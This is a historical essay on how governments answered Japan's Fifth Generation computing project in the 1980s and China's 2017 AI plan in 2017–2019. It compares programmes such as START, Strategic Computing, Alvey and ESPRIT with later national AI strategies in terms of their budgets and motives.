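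The fullest account of the Soviet case is Wolcott's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Advanced Technology* (1993), which is based partly on interviews with Soviet engineers. Wolcott found that three AI researchers, Aleksandr Narin'yani, Viktor Bryabrin and Enn Tyugu, began discussing a Soviet counterpart to the Japanese programme early in 1983. They brought in Vadim Kotov, a computer designer from Novosibirsk who had much better connections. Kotov was close to Guriy Marchuk, who chaired the State Committee for Science and Technology, which could provide money.

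Kotov also had a parallel computer, MARS, to finish. He and Marchuk had published its principles in 1978, and Marchuk's committee had been paying for its design since 1980. Kotov saw that a fifth-generation programme could bring MARS more support and wrote the machine into the proposal. Tyugu had been working since the early 1970s on his own contribution, a system that generated programs automatically. Most of START's research continued existing projects like these, and Wolcott doubts that the team could have built the main MARS prototype from scratch in three years.

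START's content owed little to Japan. The programme included artificial intelligence, but one of its two parallel computers, MARS-T, drew on the transputer, a British chip for parallel machines, and on a Swiss workstation. One of START's leaders later recalled that Marchuk's committee had first asked the group to judge how serious a threat the Japanese project was. In their report, the group wrote very little about it and mostly explained what they wanted to build.

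The Japanese project was more useful for winning official approval. START needed the consent of several ministries, the trade unions and the Military-Industrial Commission, and the final document carried 121 signatures. Wolcott reports that the organisers found it "very useful to draw strong analogies" with the Fifth Generation, because the comparison made their goals look respectable to policymakers. Once Mikhail Gorbachev was in power, the organisers promoted the same research in the language of his economic reforms.

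START finally began on 1 April 1985 and received about 5 million roubles a year. Around 200 people worked on it, and each could earn a bonus of about ten months' wages if they met the goals on time. Much of what was new about it was administrative. A law of August 1983 allowed people from different institutions to form temporary teams, and *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union* (Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott, 1989) called START the first Soviet experiment in funding particular projects through such teams instead of funding institutes. It also noted that the Academy of Sciences hoped to regain the standing in computer design it had held in the 1960s, before the country began copying IBM.

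Without Japan's announcement, MARS and Tyugu's software would probably have continued as separate projects, and START, the programme that joined them, might well not have existed. START therefore comes close to being a triggered programme, but the announcement mainly led to a new organisation for existing research, with a modest budget.

### Those who held back

START was small partly because Soviet officials had rejected something bigger. Some wanted a long programme with massive government funding. Marchuk also tried to add an industrial half and invited the heads of other computing institutes and officials from the Military-Industrial Commission to help plan it, but that half existed only on paper.

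Wolcott gives several reasons why the Soviet Union did not start a large programme. The economy was in decline, and an earlier national programme for computerised management had not lived up to its promises. Soviet factories could not make the chips, packaging and cooling systems that a new generation of supercomputers needed. A large programme would also have required military money, and START's founders did not want the bureaucracy that came with it. The CIA's then-secret *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), dated March, the month before START began, was subtitled "Little Prospect for Catching Up". The Soviet case suggests that fear of falling behind is not enough to produce a large programme.

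IBM did not join MCC. It had a reason to respond to the Japanese programme, since it was the company the planners most wanted to overtake, but it could pay for its own long-term research and had less to gain from sharing it.

Governments that sent people to Tokyo and then did nothing comparable are much harder to count than those that responded. Keliher, Ringrose, Sandholtz, and Roland and Shiman all wrote about programmes that governments launched, and a delegate whose report led to nothing leaves historians little to write about. The governments that did nothing comparable are most likely to be found among the smaller members of the European Community, because ESPRIT gave them a share in a large programme without the cost of one at home. A proper test would start from the list of delegations and trace what each government spent over the next five years. Until someone does that, the number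 of responses is weak evidence of how likely a response was.

| Body | First dated plan | Launch | Money | Evidence of Japanese influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHSIC | 1979 | 1980 | About $1 billion | Concern about Japanese chips, before the announcement |
| Semiconductor Research Corporation | 1982 | 1982 | Company contributions | Probably competition in chips |
| MCC | Early 1982 | 1983 | $50–75 million a year from companies | Strong in timing and stated aims, partial in content |
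| *La Filière Electronique* | 1980, for rising research budgets | 1983 | 140 billion francs over five years, much of it probably not new | Weak |
| West German plan | 1967, for the first of its predecessors | 1984 | About DM 3 billion over five years | Weak, perhaps some effect on timing |
| ECRC | None known before Tokyo | 1984 | Equal shares from three companies | Strong in content, weaker in motive |
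| SICS | None known before Tokyo | 1985 | State agency and companies | Strong in origin and content |
| START | 1978 for MARS, 1983 for the joint project | 1985 | About 5 million roubles a year | Strong in origin and justification, weak in content |
| SEMATECH | 1987 | 1987 | About $100 million a year from the government, matched by companies | Lost sales of memory chips |

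## What became of the programmes after launch, 1984 to 1993

If fear of the Fifth Generation project kept the Western programmes going, their budgets should have shrunk once that fear ended. If governments mainly wanted the research for their own reasons, spending should instead have changed with elections, deficits and new ministers.

It is hard to say when the Fifth Generation project stopped being frightening. DARPA's leaders had never been very afraid of it, and the companies in MCC had dropped "beating Japan" from their objectives by March 1986. But fear of Japanese industry was still growing, and it helped produce SEMATECH in 1987. A fall in spending in the mid-1980s could therefore reflect fading interest in Japan's reasoning machines, but probably not in Japanese industry as a whole.

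### The cuts to Strategic Computing

DARPA planned to spend $95 million on Strategic Computing in the 1985 budget year and $150 million a year after that. It never did. Roland and Shiman give these figures:

| Budget year | Planned ($ million) | Actual ($ million) | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 | Some chip research moved to the missile defence programme |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 | Deficit cuts |
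| 1987 | 150 | 102 | DARPA's directors preferred other projects |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 | Partial recovery |
| 1990 | 150 | Under 100 | Continuing pressure on the budget |

The 1986 figure leaves out $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University.

The programme still had supporters in Congress at the end of 1985. When the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended cutting $42 million from the 1986 budget request, Senators Jeff Bingaman, Edward Kennedy and John Glenn got the money restored. In December, President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to balance the federal budget by 1990. The Pentagon had to make half of the first $11.7 billion in cuts. Reagan exempted military personnel and missile defence, so the Pentagon's other programmes lost more. Between January and July 1986, the budget of DARPA's two main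 computing offices fell from $244.5 million to $169.4 million.

About half of that budget was for Strategic Computing, and the rest was for DARPA's ordinary computing research. Funding for Strategic Computing fell by 32 per cent, and funding for the ordinary research fell by 29 per cent. If DARPA had been abandoning a response to Japan, Strategic Computing's funding should have fallen much further than the rest.

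The same figures help estimate how much Strategic Computing added to DARPA's normal spending on computers. After the cuts, the ordinary half came to $86 million in 1986, close to the $82 million that Kahn's office had in 1982, so the programme had roughly doubled the total. The comparison is imperfect, because the 1986 figure includes a second office's robotics work, and DARPA might have raised the ordinary budget faster without a special programme. Still, it supports the view that Strategic Computing brought a real increase.

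DARPA's two computing offices took 62 per cent of the cuts to the agency's technical offices, while the offices that developed weapons had only small cuts. James Tegnalia, who ran the agency for several months and then became deputy director, cared more about weapons than computers. He helped move money to a project to improve American armour against the Soviet Union's, which cost $40 million in 1987. Robert Duncan, the director from January 1986, favoured a planned aircraft that would fly to the edge of space, which cost $100 million that year.

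Most of the people who had persuaded Congress to fund Strategic Computing, including Cooper, Kahn and Conway, had left by the end of 1985. Their successors had never used the argument about Japan and had no reason to defend the programme on those grounds.

### From reasoning machines to fast ones

Jack Schwartz, a New York University mathematician, took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987. He thought Strategic Computing was an optimistic idea that its founders had sold to Congress during the hysteria over the Fifth Generation. He believed artificial intelligence was possible in principle but that existing methods would not work on larger problems, and he compared the effort to trying to row to the Moon, where adding rowers would not help.

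Schwartz cut the office's spending on artificial intelligence and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989. As part of these cuts, DARPA cancelled the driverless vehicle in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on it. The previous November, the vehicle had reached 20 km/h on a road and steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h. The 1983 plan had called for speeds of up to 60 km/h across open country. The Army, its intended customer, was not interested. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target.

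These cuts came as Schwartz moved money towards parallel computers, which he thought were making better progress. He was openly scornful of the panic about Japan, but the cuts don't seem to be a delayed result of that fear fading, since the programme's total budget peaked in 1988, while he was in charge. His successor, Barry Boehm, restored the funding for artificial intelligence after arriving in November 1989, partly because leading researchers came to see him. By then, the Fifth Generation project had less than three years to run and few people still feared it.

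Research that Kahn had first justified by pointing to Japan came to depend partly on money from a missile defence programme aimed at the Soviet Union. When the deficit cuts came, Stephen Squires, who managed DARPA's parallel computing projects, offered the missile defence office help with its computers in return for funding. The office contributed $15.2 million in 1987 and a total of $209.2 million by 1992.

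From 1987, US government agencies planned a joint programme in high performance computing, to build faster machines for problems such as weather forecasting and aircraft design. Fear of Japan influenced the early discussions, but officials were worried about MITI's supercomputer project rather than the Fifth Generation. In January 1990 the agencies decided to argue that the country needed the machines and to say little about competitiveness, because President Bush's advisers disliked anything resembling industrial policy. That April, the White House removed DARPA's director, Craig Fields, after he put agency money into an American firm that had been talking to Japanese investors.

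The new approach worked. Bush's budget for 1992 included $638 million for high performance computing across the government, $149 million more than the year before, and in December 1991 he signed a law establishing the programme. Members of Congress had still heard plenty about Japan, so we cannot credit the change of argument alone. But government support for parallel computing continued under three different justifications in less than ten years, which suggests that none of them was essential.

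DARPA stopped publishing annual reports on Strategic Computing after 1988 and closed the programme on 30 June 1993. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed to produce machine intelligence because its parts never fitted together. The applications had to start before the research they relied on was ready, so contractors under pressure to give demonstrations used whatever they could buy. In a March 1988 demonstration, the pilot's associate needed 180 minutes for calculations that a pilot would want in 30, according to the Good Science Project, a science-policy organisation. No such system was in operational use by the end of the 1990s.

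Other parts did well. Speech recognition met or exceeded the goals of the 1983 plan. The Navy got a planning system that cut a fifteen-hour staff job to ninety minutes, and the armed forces used another to organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. The parallel machines worked but were very hard to program. In May 1993 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, criticised DARPA for investing too much in hardware while the software was still primitive, and for favouring two manufacturers.

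Roland and Shiman judge Strategic Computing a great success if its aim was to stay ahead of Japan, because the American lead in artificial intelligence and software grew over the decade. But they also credit many other programmes and companies, and note that some of Strategic Computing's own supporters thought the Japanese had been on the wrong track from the start. The United States might therefore have stayed ahead without the programme.

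### The Bide committee

Alvey avoided such cuts because its directors had committed 90 per cent of the government's £200 million within 21 months. They moved quickly partly because they feared the Treasury would take back unspent money. Researchers soon saw that the money would run out, and in April 1985 members of the research council's engineering board began discussing a successor.

Ministers already had an alternative in mind. In October 1985 John Butcher told the Commons that the government would consider any further programme in the light of European proposals (Hansard, 1985). The Treasury had always expected Alvey to end. A source told Keliher that when officials were negotiating the budget in 1982, the Treasury wanted to know when companies would be able to carry on alone.

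In early 1986 the computer industry set up a committee under Austin Bide, the head of the drug company Glaxo, to plan what should follow. It had 26 members and, unlike Alvey's committee, included customers such as Barclays Bank and the supermarket chain Sainsbury's. It reported in November 1986 and proposed a five-year programme of research, projects to apply the research, and training in computing skills. The committee gave separate sums only for the research and the projects:

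| | Total (£ million) | Government share (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 550 | 300 |
| Projects to apply the research | 500 | 125 |
| Total | 1,050 | 425 |

About £135 million of the government's money would have paid for Britain's part in ESPRIT. The rest would have funded the continuation of much of Alvey's research under a similar directorate, along with new joint projects between suppliers and their customers. The committee wanted even competing banks to develop computer systems together.

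The Bide committee also cited foreign rivals, arguing that British firms needed help because of the "growing support which competitor nations are giving their IT industry". It complained about high interest rates too, and wanted a secure domestic supply of important technology. By 1986 the threat was broader than the Fifth Generation and, if anything, more real, because Japan, the United States and the European Community all had large programmes running. If rivals' spending was what persuaded British ministers in 1983, it should have been at least as persuasive in 1986.

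More than a year passed without a decision on the plan from Bide's committee. Alvey was still running, the government was fighting over European research spending, and there was a general election in June 1987. In July Kenneth Clarke, the new minister, told an Alvey conference that industry should pay more as research came closer to the market, and the committee's plan had moved it closer. Keliher found that by late summer the Department of Trade and Industry had still not sent the Treasury a proposal. In August GEC abandoned several Alvey chip projects, including one worth £8.6 million, and blamed uncertainty about what would come next.

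The department finally announced its support for a successor in a White Paper in January 1988, according to a later parliamentary answer. It launched the Information Engineering Advanced Technology Programme that July. In December a minister told the Commons that future help for joint research would come from this programme and from European ones, "particularly Esprit" (Hansard, 1988). Hansard (1989) records an increase of £7 million for the new programme and £15 million for a separate one in opto-electronics. These sums were far below £425 million, though they were additions to national research spending, not its full cost. According to Tech Monitor, the government's White Paper on information technology left the fate of research breakthroughs to market forces and treated the computer industry as mature enough to look after itself.

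The Conservatives had held that view before anyone in London had heard of the Fifth Generation. Alvey was the exception, and the government returned to its normal policy once it had committed the programme's money. That is more consistent with the Fifth Generation speeding up funding than with it changing ministers' beliefs.

Ministers made their decision before either official report on Alvey was published, so that decision does not show that the programme had failed. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, published *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* in March 1988, two months after the White Paper. The full official study, Guy's *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology*, followed in 1991. However, researchers already evaluating Alvey had warned in October 1987 that its teams were breaking up and that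 much of the benefit could be lost.

Alvey's best-known legacy was the habit of working together. The programme supported 198 projects involving 115 firms. The journalist Stansell credited it, in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*, with getting competing companies to collaborate and drawing leading scientists back to Britain. Some of Alvey's work continued until 1991–92, well past its official five years, so researchers did not all lose their partners at once.

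### ESPRIT's growth

ESPRIT had more applicants than it could support. In 1984 the Commission received 441 proposals for its main phase and approved 108. By April 1987 it had approved 204 projects, of which 201 had started and 145 included British organisations.

In 1986 the Commission combined ESPRIT with its other research programmes in a single plan called the Framework. The Commission first asked for more than £7 billion, then lowered its request to £5.4 billion and later to £5 billion. Britain and West Germany still refused, and by the summer of 1987 only Britain did. That September the governments agreed on about £3.7 billion, with another £285 million to be discussed later.

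The British officials who spoke to Keliher blamed each other for the delay. One said Margaret Thatcher was refusing all new Community spending until other governments agreed to control the cost of farm subsidies, which meant that 1987 grants for computer scientists in France or the Netherlands depended, in effect, on a dispute over farm spending. Another thought the Department of Trade and Industry was afraid of losing part of its own budget to Brussels. Neither suggested that Japan had much to do with the delay.

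ESPRIT grew much larger after its first phase. In April 1988 the Council approved a second phase with 1.6 billion ECU of Community money over five years, compared with 750 million for the first. In 1991 it approved a third, with about 1.35 billion. Community spending on the programme therefore doubled while the Fifth Generation project was fading, the opposite of what one would expect if fear of that project had sustained the funding. Fear of Japanese and American companies may have helped, since European firms were still losing to both. The companies that received ESPRIT grants were also a strong lobby for the programme.

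Evidence of what the first phase achieved comes mostly from people who took part. The Commission said a set of shared software tools was widely used in industry, and companies demonstrated a common standard for office documents. One laboratory director told Keliher that trust between scientists in different countries mattered more than what their bosses thought of each other. "It is amazing how much more intelligent the French have become," he joked. Others complained about endless travel, and an academic said coordinating so many groups made the research very inefficient.

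European companies also signed many more agreements with each other in the early 1980s. Keliher could not tell whether ESPRIT had caused this, and the rise had started before the programme did. Treleaven again credited Japan. He wrote in 1992 that his university in London worked more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company, and traced this back to the Tokyo conference. The closer collaboration seems real, but ESPRIT is a more direct explanation for it, because all three companies had helped to plan the programme.

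### The end of the Fifth Generation

Japan's project ran for its full ten years and ended in 1992 without producing the computers whose prospect had alarmed people in 1981. ICOT did build parallel machines for logic programming, along with an operating system and a programming language for them. The largest machine had 512 processors, about half the number its planners had wanted. But hardly anyone outside the project wanted such specialised machines, because ordinary workstations had become cheap and fast. DARPA had made a similar mistake by buying its researchers Lisp machines just as the field was moving to workstations.

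MITI gave the software away, and from 1993 to 1995 a small follow-on project adapted it to run on ordinary computers. The follow-on appears to have cost less than ¥3 billion in total, based on the difference between Ishikawa's total for the main project and the totals that run to 1995. The main project had averaged more than ¥5 billion a year.

The foreign scientists who evaluated the project in 1992 judged it favourably. Treleaven praised its committees and conferences for collecting ideas from abroad and passing them quickly to Japanese companies. He also counted the original plan as an achievement, because it had given researchers everywhere a "Road Map". Roland and Shiman, who had no connection with ICOT, thought it had strengthened Japanese computing without putting Japan ahead of the United States. The project fell well short of the 1981 plan, which had promised machines that people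 could talk to and a cheap translation system.

Japan's own spending is another test of whether governments copy each other. By 1984 Japan could see Alvey, ESPRIT and Strategic Computing, which its Fifth Generation announcement had supposedly provoked. If rivals' programmes reliably led governments to spend more, MITI should have had an excellent case for a bigger budget, but it spent only about half of what it had planned. The shortfall could have had many causes, but three large foreign programmes were evidently not enough to prevent it.

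### Were programmes sold on a threat harder to sustain?

Programmes that relied more on fear of Japan to win funding may have fared worse after launch. Strategic Computing relied on it most and never reached its planned budget. Alvey relied on it somewhat less and had only a modest successor. ESPRIT's official papers hardly mentioned the Fifth Generation, and its budget doubled. A possible reason is that a rival's plan is most frightening when it is new, before anyone can see whether it works, but a research programme needs money for ten years.

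But three programmes are far too few to establish this, and each outcome has a simpler explanation. Strategic Computing was cut under a deficit law, Alvey depended on a government that disliked subsidies, and ESPRIT belonged to a Community whose research budget was growing. There are also clear exceptions. Reagan protected missile defence, which he had justified entirely by a foreign threat, from the cuts that hurt Strategic Computing. SEMATECH kept its government money until American chipmakers had recovered from Japanese competition. Both threats remained visible every year, in Soviet missiles or in lost sales, and this may matter more than whether a programme has a foreign rival at all.

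A fair test would compare similar research in the same country and year, only some of which had been justified by a rival's threat. The two halves of DARPA's computing budget in 1986 come closest to this, and both lost almost the same share of their funding.

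## National AI strategies, 2016 to 2019

Between March 2017 and February 2019, governments in North America, Europe and Asia published national plans for artificial intelligence. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. People often describe this period as a repeat of the Fifth Generation case, with China in Japan's place. The Chinese plan supposedly alarmed Western governments into producing strategies of their own.

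The order of events doesn't fit this very well. By the time China published its plan in July 2017, Canada had funded its strategy, Britain and France had started work on theirs, and the Pentagon had set up Project Maven, its first large effort to put machine learning into military use. Many accounts also describe China's plan as a reaction, either to an American company's Go-playing program or to reports from the Obama White House, so it should be tested in the same way as the others.

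### What moved China

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* that defeats at Go had played a role in China's national AI plan, according to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*. The investor Kai-Fu Lee popularised this account in a book that called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik Moment", an extract of which the Asia Society published. Harvard's Belfer Center, summarising Lee, went further and traced the whole effort to President Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the defeat, after which he set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030.

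Others point to October 2016, when the White House published the first of three reports on AI. Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* named these reports as the second of two moments that set off China's plans, AlphaGo being the first. Most of the relevant Chinese decisions can be dated:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The State Council issues "Internet Plus", a policy for bringing the internet into other industries |
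| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four Chinese agencies issue a three-year AI plan under Internet Plus |
| July 2016 | China announces fifteen science "megaprojects" to 2030, none of them devoted to AI |
| September 2016 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering convenes a committee to plan "AI 2.0" |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes its first AI report |
| February 2017 | AI 2.0 becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
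| July 2017 | The State Council releases its AI plan |

*"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the agencies wrote the plan of May 2016 to carry out the 2015 policy. The plan was probably not a response to the match, which took place only two months earlier. The agencies wanted smart homes, self-driving cars, wearable devices and robots, and an AI market worth hundreds of billions of yuan by 2018. China therefore already had an industrial policy for AI, though not yet a large research programme.

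The research programme came from the Academy of Engineering. A notice from Fudan University, *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), records that the Academy held the founding meeting of its expert committee on 1 September 2016. The Ministry of Science and Technology had commissioned it to draw up a strategy to support China's leadership in AI by 2030. That goal, the best known in the 2017 plan, was therefore already circulating about six weeks before the White House published its first AI reports.

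The notice also says that the country's leadership had approved the idea, so Xi may well have been involved, as the Belfer Center's account requires. But if the shock of March 2016 had been as great as that account suggests, AI would probably have been among the megaprojects announced in July, although the ministry could have finished its list too early to change it. AlphaGo's later victory over Ke Jie, the top Chinese player, explains even less, because it came in May 2017, three months after AI became a megaproject.

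The case for American influence rests mostly on similarities between the American and Chinese plans. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) went through the Chinese goals one by one and found that both plans included long-term research funding, cooperation with companies, talent training and work on AI's risks. Chinese officials do read American documents. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, Allen (2019) noted that their AI reports often cite American think tanks.

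However, almost any government would have included research, talent and cooperation with industry. The plan's more unusual details had domestic origins. Its research programme has five main fields: big data intelligence, cross-media intelligence (combining text, images, sound and video), swarm intelligence, hybrid intelligence (combining people and machines), and autonomous systems. Researchers associated with the Academy had proposed the same five by the end of 2016. They had also studied Japan's Fifth Generation project and considered it one of AI's major setbacks.

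People as well as fields carried over from the Academy's work to the plan. Pan Yunhe of the Academy took charge of the plan's advisory committee in November 2017, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. He also contributed to *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, an article by experts involved in the plan. They thanked the Academy's AI 2.0 project for its support.

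The White House reports could still have helped AI 2.0 become a megaproject, since that decision came four months after the first report. In March, the ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily (2017), reported that AI had also entered the premier's annual work report for the first time, and described the rise in AI's standing within a year as remarkably fast. But a committee that started work in September would have had something to propose by February even without the White House reports.

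China's science ministry had its own reasons to want a large plan. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, described it as a "waning" body that was using AI to stay relevant. The May 2016 plan had shared responsibility among four agencies. The 2017 plan put a new implementation office inside the science ministry and left out the other three (Ding 2018, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*). Britain's Department of Industry had seen a similar opportunity in 1982.

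In public, the Chinese officials cited foreign competition. The plan's opening claim is that "the world's major developed countries" are making AI a major strategy, without naming any (*Full Translation*, Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017). Wang Zhigang, a vice-minister of science, gave the same reason in a Xinhua interview the day after the plan's release, *科技部副部长解读我国首个人工智能发展规划* ("Vice-minister explains China's first AI development plan", Chen, Yu and Hu). He said the first practical step would be to start the megaproject, which had been approved five months earlier.

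On this evidence, AlphaGo probably accelerated China's programme, while the White House reports mostly supplied ideas and a justification. AlphaGo was a technical advance visible to every government, so it was a common cause rather than a rival's programme. The White House reports announced no large fund for China to match. A better example of one government reacting to another is Ding's report that China's armed forces put more into AI after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy in 2014, which sought to keep America's military lead through new technology. He also warns that Americans may be assuming that Chinese officials react to events as Americans would.

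### What foreigners thought China was spending

China's 2017 plan has no budget. Its large numbers are targets for the size of the industry in 2030, with core AI businesses reaching 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) and related ones 10 trillion. Ding explains that these figures measure gross output, which includes sales between businesses, and that the core industry's output in 2016 was only about 10 billion yuan. The drafters told officials to "fully use existing finances" and to attract private money. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), which lists funding for national strategies, has "N/A" for China.

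Foreign commentators guessed at how much China would spend. Three days after China's AI plan was released, Axios wrote in *China declares AI war with US* (2017) that China seemed to intend to spend "much, much more" on AI research than the United States, but acknowledged that nobody had comprehensive numbers. In 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's intelligence chief, estimated China's AI spending at $12 billion for 2017 and expected it to reach at least $70 billion by 2020.

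In December 2019 Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University made the first careful estimate of the Chinese government's spending on AI research and development. They put the 2018 total between $2 billion and $8.4 billion. The range is wide because much of the spending is secret or hard to classify, but even the upper figure is far below those that had alarmed Washington.

China's Ministry of Science and Technology offered 560 million yuan (about $80 million) of central government money for 22 research tasks in the megaproject's 2020 call for proposals, *科技创新 2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*. Applicants in two of the four research areas had to bring at least twice the amount of their grant from other sources, and those working on chips had to at least match theirs.

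This was one programme in one year, and local governments may have spent more than Beijing. The city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan came out. However, such funds are also announcements, and they usually rely on private investors. Ding adds that critics thought earlier megaprojects merely repackaged existing programmes. It is therefore unclear how much new money the plan brought, which makes it hard to claim that other governments matched it.

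Foreign observers also disagreed about how binding the plan was. The *New York Times* article *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* compared it to the Apollo programme. Creemers, one of the plan's translators, thought it was "not a moonshot" because it lacked a single clear objective. He saw it as a wish list with little explanation of how to achieve it, and thought some phrases were there only to soothe rival agencies. He still expected considerable resources to follow. He also thought its drafters were mainly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of health care for an ageing population, which had been a favourite theme of Japan's planners in 1981.

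Specialists corrected some of this quickly. In February 2018 New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* criticised "numerous unfounded reports" that China had overtaken the United States. A month later Ding published a rough index of AI capability that gave China 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. But in the meantime American officials and commentators had begun to use the plan as an argument, much as an earlier generation had used Feigenbaum's book.

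### Canada and Europe

Canada came first, with a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy that received 125 million Canadian dollars in the federal budget of 22 March 2017, four months before China's plan. The money paid for research centres in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The government said it was worried that Canadian researchers were in demand abroad and that the benefits of their work would leave with them. Chinese scholars knew that Canada had acted before China: a book by Tencent's research institute and a government institute, which Ding translated in part, placed China after the United States and Canada in releasing a national strategy.

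| Government | First dated step | Main announcement | Headline figure | Likely role of China's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | March 2017 | March 2017 | C$125 million | None |
| Britain | March 2017 | April 2018 | Up to £950 million | Little |
| France | January 2017 | March 2018 | €1.5 billion by 2022 | Justification, perhaps acceleration |
| European Commission | October 2017 | April 2018 | €1.5 billion for 2018–2020 | Justification, perhaps acceleration |
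| Germany | Early 2018 | November 2018 | About €3 billion by 2025 | Unclear |

In its digital strategy of 1 March 2017, the British government announced a review of the AI industry, to be led by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the executive Jérôme Pesenti. Their report that October was mostly about how AI could help the economy grow. The "sector deal" that followed in April 2018 had a headline figure of up to £950 million, of which £342 million came from existing budgets. Another £603 million was newly allocated, but it included contributions from companies and universities. As with Alvey, the headline figure is a poor guide to how much the Treasury added. China's plan came out during this process and could have affected the final sum, but the British government had already decided to act.

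In France, President François Hollande's government began work on a national AI plan, called France IA, in January 2017, and the report came out in March. Emmanuel Macron won the presidency in May, and in September his government asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, for a new study. In March 2018 Macron promised €1.5 billion for AI by 2022. Villani wrote a good deal about American and Chinese dominance, and Macron used the same argument. But a new president who wanted to promote technology had reason enough to replace his predecessor's plan with a larger one, so China may have been mainly a justification for the spending.

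It is a more open question whether a rival's programme prompted the European Commission's AI funding. European heads of government asked the Commission for an approach to AI in October 2017, three months after China's plan, and it published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* on 25 April 2018. In it, the Commission mentioned China's plan, its goal of leading the world by 2030 and its "massive investments". The Commission promised €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020, or about €500 million a year, up from roughly €275 million a year from 2014 to 2017.

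The extra money for AI came from Horizon 2020, the Union's research programme, whose total budget governments had settled in 2013. The apparent acceleration was therefore the Commission giving AI a larger share of money it already had. Its more ambitious figure, €20 billion of investment by the end of 2020, depended mostly on companies and member states. The communication also presented the United States as a rival, and American companies had a larger presence in Europe than Chinese ones.

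Germany's governing parties agreed to draw up an AI plan in their coalition agreement of early 2018, and the cabinet adopted a strategy that November. The government intended to provide about €3 billion by 2025, and the 2019 budget set aside €500 million of this for 2019 and later years. Going by the dates, China's plan could have prompted the German one, since it came before Germany's first firm commitment. Germany could equally have been responding to France. The French president had announced his own strategy a few weeks after the coalition agreement, and his government was already discussing a joint research centre with Berlin. Machine learning was also improving quickly everywhere, and by then a large European country without an AI strategy would have looked odd.

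### The United States

The Pentagon's interest in AI predated China's plan by years. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, had led the Third Offset strategy since 2014, with China and Russia in mind. On 26 April 2017 he signed the memorandum that created Project Maven. Its first task, unrelated to China's plan, was to use machine learning to pick out objects in drone video, because the military was collecting far more footage of Islamic State than analysts could watch.

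Bob Work left office that July, a few days before China released its plan, and soon began to cite it. In November he told Breaking Defense that Washington should respond at its highest levels, as it had after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, according to a summary in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt and Bob Work* (2017). *China's artificial intelligence strategy poses credible threat US tech leadership*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, likewise called for a "surge of focus and funding". For at least three years, Work had wanted the armed forces to use more AI, and China's plan gave him a better argument.

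The White House did not respond quickly. It was still "silent" in February 2018, in the words of the *New York Times* headline, seven months after China's release. The American programmes came over the following year:

| Programme | Date | Money | What existed before China's plan | Likely role of China's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | April 2017 | Within the defence budget | The project itself | None |
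| Joint AI Center | June 2018 | About $1.7 billion planned over six years | Maven | Acceleration |
| National Security Commission on AI | August 2018 | $10 million | No known draft | Closest to a trigger |
| AI Next | September 2018 | More than $2 billion, partly for existing programmes | Much of the research | Justification |
| American AI Initiative | February 2019 | No new money | The 2016 White House research plan | Justification, perhaps acceleration |

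Patrick Shanahan, Work's successor, created the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 to build on Maven and help all the armed services adopt AI. The centre later took over some of Maven's work. Maven's managers had always meant their project to be a first step, so some expansion was likely. By 2018 the Pentagon's official strategy had also made competition with China and Russia its main concern, ahead of terrorism. China's AI plan fitted that change well, but it was one of many concerns, including missiles, ships and the South China Sea. The plan may have led the Pentagon to create the centre sooner or make it larger.

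In September 2018 DARPA, the agency behind Strategic Computing, announced that AI Next would invest more than $2 billion over several years in "new and existing programs", so the headline figure does not show how much was new. In 2016 DARPA had begun a programme on machine-learning systems that can explain their decisions, and in early 2017 it had begun one on systems that keep learning after training. Both were the kind of research that AI Next was meant to promote, so DARPA did not need China to prompt its interest in the subject.

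The American measure that looks most like a response to China's July 2017 AI plan came from Congress. In March 2018 Elise Stefanik, a Republican member of the House, introduced a bill for a national commission on AI and security, and Congress included one in the defence authorisation act that President Trump signed on 13 August. The law told the commission to study America's competitiveness and foreign investment in AI. No draft from before China's plan is known, and the focus on competitiveness suggests that Congress had a rival in mind. But AlphaGo, China's companies or the Pentagon's own warnings could also have prompted that concern, and Congress gave the commission only $10 million. The members chose Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as chairman and Robert Work as his deputy.

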